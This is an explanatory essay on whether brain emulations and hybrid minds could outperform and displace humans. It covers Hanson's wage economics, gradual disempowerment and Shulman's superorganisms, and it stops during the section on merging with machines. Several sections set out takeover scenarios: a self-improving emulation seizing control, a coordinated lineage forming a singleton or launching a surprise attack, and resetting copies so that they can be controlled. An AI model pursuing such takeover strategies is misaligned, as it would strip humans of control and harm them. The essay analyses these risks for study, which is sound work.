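# Emulated and hybrid minds: could they outperform humans, and would that be an existential risk?

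## What emulated and hybrid minds are, and what would make them an existential risk

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to build a software model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The running model is called an emulation, an "upload" or an "em". A hybrid mind combines living nervous tissue and computing hardware in a single thinking system. A mind in software could run faster than a living brain, and anyone with the file could copy it. Some writers therefore expect such minds to displace humans. Others expect them to protect us from stranger kinds of artificial intelligence, to arrive too late to make a difference, or to be successors we should welcome.

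No one has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places all modelling of the whole human brain at the proof-of-concept stage. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece that anyone has mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre and contains roughly 16,000 neurons, of which researchers had fully checked 104.

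### Scan, interpret, run

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford, divide the project into three capabilities.

The first is scanning, which destroys the brain. After death, a technician would fix the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each one, most likely with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, can be 50 nanometres across or less, so the workshop's participants assumed a scan that resolves 5 by 5 nanometres within slices 50 nanometres thick.

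Software then interprets the stack of images by tracing each neuron through it, finding the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating how each part responds to signals. This produces a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and their connections, and a set of update rules. The update rules describe locally how the state of the brain's parts changes from moment to moment, including the changes in neurons and synapses through which the brain learns from experience. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a wiring map alone does not show firing rates or the timing of signals, so modellers also want recordings from living brains.

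Finally, a computer runs the model step by step, feeding it sights and sounds and passing its outputs to a real or simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in the web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that emulating a human brain would take about ten billion billion operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory.

None of these steps requires a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders need a list of the brain's parts and the local rules those parts follow, and could have both without knowing why a given patch of cortex is laid out as it is. That makes emulation attractive as engineering, but it also means that builders could create a working mind without being able to explain its choices.

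The plan depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the fine workings no longer matter to the behaviour of the whole. If no such level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program will do without following each electron through the chip. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody yet knows whether the brain has it. Most workshop participants guessed that a model would need at least the firing of individual neurons and perhaps the chemistry inside them, though two thought that some protein-level detail might be necessary at first.

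### What separates an emulation from its neighbours

A simulation matches a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also matches the inner causes that produce them. Sandberg and Bostrom define this mathematically for a system whose state x changes with inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs from a similar starting state lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow, so no copy would track its original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

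Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or find it missing.

Emulations could also succeed to different degrees, which matters for the argument about risk. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap calls an emulation "species generic" if it shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular, and "individual" if it keeps most of one person's memories and skills. The further levels are an emulation that can fill a human job, one that has conscious experience, and one that counts as the same person continuing to live. An emulation might do a lawyer's work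 perfectly well without feeling anything. The roadmap sets these last three levels aside as poorly understood.

Neuromorphic AI is built on principles taken from the brain without copying any particular person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes it from brain emulation by how closely the system copies the brain, and says that a system that borrows only a few key insights might turn out very unlike a human. Purpose-built AI, such as today's language models, is AI that people train or program from scratch. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, however it is built.

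Recent writing about "digital twins" of the brain describes something different from an emulation. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, in which a twin stays linked to a living brain through repeated measurements, so that it changes as the person does. An emulation needs no such link once it is running, and it would start to diverge from its original with its first new experience.

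Hybrid minds come in several forms. A person with a brain-computer interface has electrodes or other sensors that pass signals between the brain and a machine. In a partly replaced brain, hardware would do the work of lost or removed tissue. Living neurons on a chip grow over electrodes, which stimulate the cells and read their responses. Patients already use simple interfaces and laboratories keep neurons on chips, but this doesn't show that a hybrid could think better than an unaided person. There is no sharp line between replacing a brain and emulating it. If surgeons could replace a brain piece by piece until no tissue remained, the result would be a mind running on a new physical material, or substrate.

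It is an open question whether consciousness depends on what a mind is made of as well as how it is organised. If it does, a computer could reproduce all of a person's behaviour without being conscious, as the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) observes in *Replication Ethics*. He adds that even a conscious emulation need not be the same person as the original.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The damage must be global and irreversible. A world war with conventional weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

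An existential disaster need not involve human extinction, as Bostrom's example of an emulation disaster shows. Suppose emulations arrive before human-level AI, and one of them gets more hardware, higher speed and a streamlined design. It uses its greater intelligence to improve itself again, and repeats the process until it far surpasses everyone else. It then stops anyone else from uploading, and the future comes to reflect the preferences of one selfish mind. Billions of humans might live on under its rule, but Bostrom still counts this as an existential disaster because the world would realise only a tiny part of what had been possible and desirable. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without an existential disaster, if every human chose to become an emulation and their civilisation flourished. Earth-originating intelligent life would then carry on.

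Displacement means that humans lose work, resources and control to other minds, whether or not humans die out. For example, emulations might take nearly all paid jobs and own most of the wealth, while humans live comfortably on rents and pensions but have little say in large decisions. The emulations might also build a free and varied civilisation that any human may join. Many people would hate to live through that change, but it would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because the potential of intelligent life would remain intact.

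Small changes to the scenario would change whether it counts as an existential risk. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, notes in *Whole brain emulation* that digital people would neither die nor physically age, so their existence could lock in one set of values for a very long time or, in the worst cases, stable totalitarianism. The definition of existential risk also depends on a value judgement, since Bostrom concedes that nobody can tell which narrow futures are disasters without first knowing what is desirable.

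### From better performance to catastrophe

The worry that emulated or hybrid minds would be an existential risk because they would outdo us can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. People can build such minds in time to matter.
2. The minds would outperform humans at most valued work, at an affordable cost.
3. Minds that outperform humans would gain resources and take over decisions.
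4. Humans could not keep those minds trustworthy or share power with them.
5. The resulting world would lack most of what is valuable.

If all five premises hold, the outcome is an existential catastrophe. "In time" in the first premise means before some other technology determines the outcome. 80,000 Hours thinks people will probably be able to emulate brains this century, unless other forms of AI come first and change the course of events.

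Emulations could satisfy the second premise without being geniuses. An emulation no cleverer than its original could run at five times real time, which gives it five subjective hours for every hour on the clock, and its owner could make a thousand copies. The cost clause matters as much as the speed, because an emulation of a brilliant engineer won't displace anyone if it costs more per useful hour than the engineer does.

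That these minds would be better than us does not by itself mean we are in danger, though people often stop at this premise as if it did. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without having any resources or authority. Whether more capable minds gain power also depends on who owns them, what the law lets them hold, and whether people who refuse their advice lose out to people who accept it. Even if they gain power over us, that need not be dangerous. A patient under anaesthetic is wholly in the surgeon's power, and relies on the surgeon's motives and on institutions that punish abuse. The fourth premise claims that nothing comparable would work for minds of this kind. Even a complete handover may not be a tragedy, since every generation of parents eventually gives up the world to its children. The fifth premise concerns whether a handover to emulations would be relevantly similar.

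The argument needs all five premises, so the probability of its conclusion by this route is the probability of the first premise, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For illustration, since nobody has measured these probabilities, a reader who gave each premise 80 per cent, granted the ones before it, would arrive at about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the result is about 3 per cent. A reader can therefore find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely, but even a 3 per cent chance of permanent ruin would be alarming.

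The main positions disagree over different premises. Writers who expect displacement accept the first three premises and at least the part of the fourth about sharing power. They need the fifth only if they also call the result an existential catastrophe.

Those who think that emulation would protect humanity deny the fourth premise. They hope that a copy of a decent person would keep that person's motives and could then help to make other AI safe. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, argues more cautiously that emulation is not a stable resting point but may help people to build safe AI. Advocates of merging with machines deny the same premise for a different reason, which is that humans who became hybrids would hold some of the power themselves. The hope for emulations requires the individual kind, faithful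 to one trusted person's character. A rougher copy could do the work, and so satisfy the second premise, without offering that reassurance. 80,000 Hours also warns that human motives might not survive in so alien a digital environment, and that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with.

People who think emulations will come too late reject the first premise. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. Respondents rated brain simulations as the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. 89 per cent thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. This is only indirect evidence about emulations, because a working emulation without experience would not count as a digital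 mind under the survey's definition.

Those who would welcome digital successors can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. For many of them, the case for welcoming successors depends on emulations having experiences worth having, so Kent's doubt about the substrate challenges it. None of these positions rests mainly on rejecting the second premise, although a firm finding that emulations and hybrids could not affordably outperform people would also defeat the argument for existential risk.

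Even if the argument is wrong, emulation research could be dangerous in other ways. Scans and models of the brain might teach engineers enough to build neuromorphic AI before any emulation runs, and 80,000 Hours reports Bostrom's view that neuromorphic AI is less safe than other forms. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a similar concern, that brain data could help someone finish a dangerous AI. However, Carboncopies reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Sandberg discussed the problem and concluded that emulation research may not help AI research very much, since copying a brain need not depend on understanding its algorithms. Even if emulations came first, people might later build a more capable AI anyway. Humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, and 80,000 Hours warns that the total risk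 could be higher than if emulations had not come first.

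## The case that emulated minds would displace humanity

The case for displacement begins with ordinary labour economics and doesn't require anyone to wish humans harm. If an emulation can do a job, and its hardware rents for less than the job pays, someone can profit by copying it. The copies then compete with one another and with humans, and pay falls. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) followed this reasoning to a world in which emulations do most of the work. He later expanded the scenario into the book *The Age of Em* (2016). In both, he assumes that people learn to copy brains before they learn to write human-level software from scratch, since otherwise the software would take the jobs first.

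### Copying until wages reach the price of hardware

Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and is offered money to make a copy of herself. She doesn't mind having a double, so her decision depends only on whether the copy would earn enough to find its life worth living. If lawyers earn far more than that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware, repay the loan and still be glad to exist. She agrees, and she has the same reason to agree to each further copy until lawyers' pay has fallen to her minimum. Even if most emulations refused such offers, a few who accepted would be enough to lower wages this far, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. There would then be more lawyers than ever, but many of the original lawyers would be out of work, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of the same person.

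Suppose legal work pays $50 an hour and the hardware for one emulation rents for $5 per hour of work. The first copy makes a profit of $45 an hour, which is a strong incentive to make another. If competition pushes pay down to $20, a copy still makes $15 an hour, and further copying remains profitable until pay falls to about $5. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so speed makes little difference to the profit per hour of work. Hardware for an emulation running at five times human speed would rent for $25 per clock hour, and the emulation would do five hours' work in that time.

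A human lawyer who needs $15 an hour to live would be unable to cover her expenses well before pay reached its lowest level. At $5 an hour, a 40-hour week would earn her $200 towards expenses of $600. She could retrain, but an emulation could borrow to learn the same trade and spread the cost over many copies of itself. Hanson told Gizmodo that pay for a job must fall to the hardware rent, plus the cost of training an emulation divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. Suppose training costs $2 million and each copy works for 10,000 hours. Training then adds $200 to the cost of each hour if there is one copy, but only 20 cents if there are a thousand.

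Wages need not fall all the way to the cost of running an emulation. Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of hardware and utility costs once developers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. If those costs were $5, wages could be as high as $20, and the human lawyer could still barely get by. But computing costs keep falling in his scenario, and at $1 the most an emulation would earn is $4. The argument therefore depends on hardware becoming much cheaper than keeping a human body alive, and humans would keep their jobs if emulating a brain stayed expensive.

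More workers also mean more production, and for the last few centuries wages rose even as the human population grew. Hanson explains that this happened because wealth grew faster than the population. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. A factory could produce hardware for emulations as fast as it produces other machines, and each copy would arrive fully trained. Total wealth would still rise, but more slowly than the number of workers sharing it.

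Some obstacles would delay the fall in wages in certain trades, but they would not make human labour any cheaper to supply. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so Hanson expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. Many copies of one person would think alike, which is a handicap in creative work. New workers also learn mostly from colleagues, and at first those colleagues would be humans, who think more slowly than emulations.

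### Living on capital

Hanson thinks people who can no longer earn a living could live on what they own. If they hold land, shares in companies and stakes in the firms that lend to emulations, much of what emulations earn will go to them, and he writes that they "could stop working, yet get richer and richer."

His growth estimates make this more plausible. In *The Age of Em* he expects the world economy to double every few weeks. Suppose it doubles every month, the lawyer's savings grow at the same rate, and her living costs stay at $2,600 a month. If she starts with $10,000, she has $20,000 after a month and $17,400 once she has paid her living costs. After a year she has about $30 million. But if she starts with $2,000, she has $1,400 left after the first month and $200 after the second, and in the third she cannot pay her bills. On these assumptions, whether someone becomes rich or goes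 broke without help depends on whether they start with more or less than one month's expenses.

Hanson wants politicians to tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He concedes that governments often fail to find such deals and may struggle to identify the losers. The tax would also look odd, because it would take money from very poor emulations and give it to relatively rich humans. More recent writing about AI proposes more schemes. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes proposals for a universal basic income, perhaps with limits on borrowing against future payments so that people cannot impoverish themselves.

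Humans in this scenario would be displaced, as defined earlier, but comfortable. Hanson expects total wealth to grow fast while humans' share of it falls, and he compares them to today's retirees, "who we rarely kill or steal from". In 1994 he called humans in this position "a rich but marginalized lineage". The economist Bryan Caplan, a frequent critic of Hanson, reported in a post at Econlib that the two nearly agreed that humans would go on consuming well above subsistence while far more numerous intelligent machines earned only enough to run. None of this is a firm prediction. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

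### Would emulations respect human property?

Shares and pensions are claims on what others produce, and they have value only as long as courts and governments enforce them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments look after ordinary people largely because they need them. The paper is about AI in general, but the argument also applies to emulations because it requires only that machines can replace human labour and judgement.

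About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms cater to human wants because humans have wages to spend. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and fight, which has pushed governments to educate people and give them a say. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government that barely taxes its citizens can more easily ignore them, and can use its money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

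Redistribution does not solve this problem. If the state taxes the machine economy and pays everyone a pension, citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people rely on politics to correct the economy when politicians have less reason to listen to them.

The mildest outcome they describe is relative disempowerment, in which humans stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. Hanson predicts something close to this. In absolute disempowerment, humans struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if the lawyer's living costs double every month along with the economy, her $10,000 runs out in the fourth month instead of making her a millionaire. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*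 (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Humans might also own the wrong kinds of capital. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that factories earned far higher returns than land during the industrial revolution, so industrialists who started with much less soon overtook the landowners. The lawyer's sums assumed that her savings would grow as fast as the whole economy, but the gains might go mainly to the owners of new kinds of capital. By contrast, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that replacing labour will entrench those who are already powerful. The two essays disagree about which owners would win, but neither gives much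 reason to think that someone whose main asset was her ability to work would do well.

Owning everything on paper may not protect humans either. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that kings who had absolute power in theory often became figureheads who captured little of the surplus. He thinks that in an economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, a small group of "legacy humans" who neither produce anything nor make decisions might not keep their property rights in practice. A reader commenting on the essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* wrote that groups seem rarely, if ever, to have kept political power after losing all their economic power, and mentioned the European aristocracy.

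Hanson replies that robbing humans would be dangerous for emulations too. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he writes, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Emulations with savings would depend on the same courts and banks as humans, so seizing human property would make their own less safe. He recommends integrating emulations into human society as fully as possible, because violence is more common between groups that live apart.

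But in *The Age of Em*, most emulations live in a few hot, dense cities and typically run at a thousand times human speed, while humans live far away on the margins. Hanson also suggests that the whole era might last only a year or two by the clock. A human who wants to draw on her investments after two years is therefore asking typical emulations to honour her claim for two thousand years of their own experience, and few property rights have lasted that long. Hanson himself says that instability in the emulations' civilisation would limit how long humans and slow-running retired emulations could expect to live.

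Unlike other AI, emulations would remember being human, and many would have living relatives, but this may not help humans much. A government that needed emulations' work and taxes would have to satisfy them, but it might neglect its biological citizens.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. He says they include plenty of feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise, and sometimes reverse it. Drawing on the historian Alex Roland, he argues that technology creates possibilities but people decide whether to act on them.

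This is a good objection to treating displacement as inevitable, and Hanson too expects voters to be outraged by "machine-people" who undercut their wages. Resistance is likely to work best early, while employers and armies still need humans, but that may also be when it seems least urgent. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, human wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. Jedlička also expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause serious conflict of its own, so his argument is only partly reassuring.

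If emulations become cheap, humans would probably lose paid work and most of their economic influence. Destitution is less certain. Duvenaud says it is "definitely not a foregone conclusion" that humans would lose their property, since such a rich economy could keep them alive very cheaply.

### Selection among the copies

Copying would also change what kinds of mind make up the population. Suppose that 1 per cent of emulations belong to a lineage that makes 10 per cent more copies per cycle than everyone else. The lineage starts with one member for every 99 other emulations, and each cycle multiplies that ratio by 1.1. It makes up half the population after n cycles, where 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n is about 48. After another 48 cycles, it makes up 99 per cent.

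At 25 years per generation, 48 cycles would take humans 1,200 years. The pattern would probably break down long before that, because laws and religions change and children often reject their parents' values. At one cycle a week, emulations would complete 48 cycles in eleven months, and each copy would start with exactly the values of its original. This calculation assumes that the lineage keeps its 10 per cent advantage throughout. If rivals imitate its habits, the lineage itself will spread more slowly, but its habits will still become dominant.

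Hanson expects this process to favour people who will work for very little and who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed it up by looking for the candidates most likely to repay. A lineage that copied itself recklessly would grow until it ran out of money, so the winners in the long run would be those who earned the highest return on all their spending, including spending on leisure. They would give up "frills" that did not make them more productive. They would also come to see the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

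Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that Hanson had underestimated how strange the population of emulations would be. He asked why employers who could pick a tiny number of humans to copy wouldn't choose the most "robot-like", meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He was criticizing Hanson's habit of predicting how emulations would behave from how typical humans do. His argument also strengthens the case for worrying about selection, because employers could produce much of its effect in the first round of copying, before any lineage out-reproduced another.

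### Takeover and runaway competition

Displacement is an existential risk only if the world that follows loses most of its value. Bostrom has described two ways emulations could cause this. One is the takeover described earlier, in which a single self-improving emulation imposes objectionable values on the future. In the other, from *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), unrestrained competition among emulations largely eliminates happiness, conscious experience and humour without anyone intending it, because minds without these traits do better.

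The wage example shows how competition could have this effect. If hardware costs $5 an hour and an emulation spends one hour in ten enjoying itself, it has to earn about $5.56 in each working hour to cover that cost. A rival that never stops working can accept $5. Unless the hour off makes the first emulation at least 11 per cent more productive in the other nine, it will lose its job and eventually be unable to pay for its hardware. Music, friendship and jokes would likewise survive only if they raised productivity enough to make up for the time they took. Consciousness could be lost too if engineers could make a cheaper version of a mind that did the same work without it, although nobody knows whether that is possible.

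Hanson thinks emulations would keep more of their humanity than this. Brains are complicated and poorly understood, so engineers could make small tweaks but couldn't usefully reorganise a mind. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely, and more likely to have weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting. The traits that support social life should last longest. He also believes most emulations would find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier.

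If minds are that hard to alter, takeover also becomes less likely, because Bostrom's selfish emulation would need to rebuild its own intelligence to take over. But this protection may not last. In 1994 Hanson wrote that people might eventually understand brains well enough to merge copies or split off parts of minds. He said the upload era would then be over and that it was hard to see what would come after. Bostrom's worry about competition is mainly about that later period, so Hanson's account of the upload era does not address it.

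### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He also argued that these groups would find it unusually easy to take control.

Self-sacrifice would be profitable because a group whose members accept deletion can give each task to a fresh copy at its mental peak and then erase that copy. Shulman doesn't think such people would be hard to find. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, slightly more than thought the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives may regard being replaced by a copy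 saved last night as no worse than losing the memory of an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an emulation that cared only about its own descendants would want them to care about one another.

Once wages are close to the cost of renting hardware, a small advantage is enough to drive out competitors. Suppose independent emulations earn $5 an hour and pay $5 an hour in rent. A superorganism that gets 20 per cent more work from the same machine can pay up to $6. As it expands and bids for hardware, rents rise above $5 and the independents can no longer afford to run.

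A government could forbid this within its borders, but Shulman expects competition between countries to undermine the ban. If two economies start out equal, and one doubles every four weeks because its country allows superorganisms while the other doubles every eight weeks because its country forbids them, then after 24 weeks the first has grown 64-fold and the second 8-fold. The first economy is now eight times the size of the second, and the second country must either change its laws or hope that the first leaves it alone.

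Shulman thinks superorganisms would also be more willing to go to war. He imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Each could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. The individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death if their side attacked, so the threat of retaliation deters them. It would not deter the superorganisms, because they could rebuild their numbers on new hardware and already delete and replace their members every day.

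The example is alarming partly because such an economy could recover so fast. Regrowing from 10 per cent takes a little over three doublings, or about three months at one doubling every four weeks, and the rival is gone for good. But the example includes only two powers. A third that stayed out of the war would be ten times as strong as the winner, so an attacker with several rivals would have good reason to hesitate. Superorganisms also need hardware to achieve their aims, and Hanson expects emulations to fear the destruction of war even if they do not fear death. Shulman shows that one reason for restraint would disappear, but not that such powers would usually attack.

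Shulman concludes that superorganisms raise the risk of takeover but lower the risk of runaway competition. They could staff an army, bureaucracy and police with copies whose values never drift, which makes it easier to establish a singleton, a single world-level decision-making order that no rival can challenge. A singleton could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and either could prevent the competition that erodes what people value. Shulman adds that emulations might acquire "quite inhuman values" before they unite, so he recommends selecting and testing the earliest ones very carefully.

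### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values are an easy way to get it. Evolution and business have both had a long time to produce large groups with the same values, and have succeeded mainly on a small scale. The parts of one brain are more united than a family or a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values drift. Hanson also doubts that anyone can store a mind's values in a small separate file and copy it everywhere, because values may be mixed up with everything else in the mind. Finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of resources, and even perfect agreement about goals doesn't guarantee good teamwork.

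Shulman proposes preventing drift by repeatedly replacing emulations with fresh copies of one saved state. Hanson objects that this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge this learning into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Human minds are also already well adapted to loyal teams, so screening emulations for even greater loyalty might make them less agile.

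Hanson also thinks most of the benefits are available without any of this. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to receive certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Farming families have long lived with a similar rule, since they might starve if they could not grow enough on their land. Emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway to protect them from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and applying those rights among copies of the same person would cost little more.

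His point about scale is persuasive. A 20 per cent advantage in a labour market might let one kind of worker dominate a trade, but it doesn't explain why one set of values should govern the world. Hanson accepts that workers trained for the same job would often be copies of one emulation, and so would coordinate somewhat better. He later went further in *The Age of Em*, where the thousand most productive families of copies earn most of the wages, their members trust one another more than relatives do today, and most emulations are temporary copies that end after a short task. Shulman predicted much of this, but Hanson's scenario has a thousand such families and no single ruler.

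The reply is weaker against Shulman's other route to a singleton, a treaty. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce an agreement with joint teams of inspectors, copied from each side and regularly reset so that they could not take secrets back to their own side. This needs only enough reliable copies to staff the inspections, not a single set of values for everyone or a single template for every job. Hanson's objection about lost innovation hardly applies to inspectors, because they are meant to stay the same.

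Hanson's contracts offer little protection to humans. Under his rule an emulation's life ends when it can no longer pay, and the lineages that accept such terms and work hardest will still outbid the rest. A human who can't pay for land and food faces the same market without having agreed to the terms. If Hanson is right that shared values do not scale, both takeover and Shulman's remedy for competition become less likely. The thousand families would go on competing, and Hanson himself says in *The Age of Em* that regulating copying would take strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage.

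## The case that emulation or merging with machines would protect humanity

The writers in the last section treated emulations as the danger. Others think purpose-built AI is the greater danger, because its makers would have to get its motives right from scratch. They hope that human minds in software, or human brains joined to machines, could protect us from it. The argument requires only that emulations be safer than the other routes to AGI, as Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of how brain research might make AI safer.

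### Why a copied brain might be safer

Mineault and colleagues list three reasons that Bostrom gave in 2014 for preferring emulation. One is that people and emulations could understand each other. People have a lifetime's practice at guessing what others want and noticing when they are lying, and they could use it on an emulation. If an emulation went wrong, it might also do so in familiar ways that people could guard against, as companies do when they audit their treasurers because they know how people embezzle.

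This familiarity may not last if emulations run much faster than humans think. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience almost three years between daily conversations with its supervisor. Mineault and colleagues accept that we might be unable to reason about minds that run much faster than ours.

Bostrom's next reason is that an emulation should inherit human motives and values. Developers of a purpose-built AI have to instil concern for other people, whereas a copy of a kind person would already have it if the copying preserved it. But a copy would also inherit aggression and the desire for power. Mineault and colleagues imagine copying Gandhi, and note that even identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy in new circumstances might not behave as the original did. They would prefer to reproduce only selected features of the brain, such as robust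 perception and the ability to cooperate.

The last reason is that emulation should arrive slowly and visibly. It is a brute-force project that needs huge investments in scanning and recording equipment, so outsiders could see it coming, whereas a scientific insight could suddenly speed up another kind of AI. 80,000 Hours adds that researchers will very probably emulate a simple animal, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, before they emulate a person, which would give society some time to prepare. But coarse early simulations might help engineers build better ones, which could make the later stages go faster than expected.

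I expect the warning to be the most dependable of these advantages because it doesn't rely on anyone's good character, but it applies only until the first human emulation runs.

Many people who have studied the options share Bostrom's hope but don't expect to act on it soon. Mineault and colleagues report that participants at a recent workshop judged emulation to be potentially neuroscience's most valuable contribution to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

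### Emulations as safety researchers

Salamon and Shulman would use emulations to work out how to build safe AI. Salamon argues that a world with emulations could not stay as it is, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. She expects our own world to be equally temporary. Both could end in extinction, permanent totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself and people might or might not control the process. She thinks a period of emulation would probably make a controlled explosion more likely.

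Salamon's main reason is that emulation could give researchers more time to work on safety. In a race to build AI, each side is tempted to skip safety work to finish first. She notes that the United States built a nuclear bomb four years before any other country. If the leader in an AI race were also four years ahead, reached emulation first and ran its researchers as emulations at a thousand times human speed, those researchers would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures.

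The number depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. At five times human speed, the same lead gives the researchers only twenty years. The number also counts only thinking time, and some safety research needs experiments. If testing an AI takes a week of computing, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would wait about nineteen subjective years for the result. The leader would also have to spend the time on safety when it could use the same researchers to extend its lead.

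Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months, as computers improve. Salamon sees an advantage in emulations because they would speed up along with the computers. The AI programs they were studying would not keep getting faster relative to them, so they could more easily keep track of what those programs were doing.

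Resetting emulations to a saved state, as Shulman's superorganisms would, could also help an organisation control its staff. It could test how an emulation behaved in many situations and then use it only in carefully limited roles. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates can be watched at any moment, and admits that the picture is dystopian and that people might reject it on moral grounds. She thinks emulations might be more careful than we are even without such controls, because they could live indefinitely, and so would have more to lose, and because they would already have lived through one radical technological change.

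Emulations might not stay human enough to help protect humanity. Salamon suggests that emulated researchers could enhance their own minds, but warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. At a 2019 workshop summarised by Carboncopies, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, asked what would happen if highly capable emulations that were not quite human gained some advantage by giving up part of their humanity. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told the same workshop that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineers would do better to design it directly. Salamon could accept this point about efficiency, since she wants emulations for their reliability.

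### Merging to keep pace

Randal Koene, who founded Carboncopies, wants people to become emulations themselves. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene starts from the claim that competition and natural selection operate at every scale, and argues that minds that can adapt to many environments will come to occupy most of the inhabited universe. Human brains evolved to spread genes in just one environment. Koene thinks we care more about the survival of our ways of thinking than about our DNA, so we should move those ways of thinking onto substrates where they can compete.

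Koene calls emulation "the most conservative approach" to this, because it reproduces what the brain already does without redesigning it. Once a mind was running in software, its owner could examine every operation and make small, tentative changes. Koene insists on small changes because he suspects that human intelligence depends on a delicate balance and that most modifications would endanger survival.

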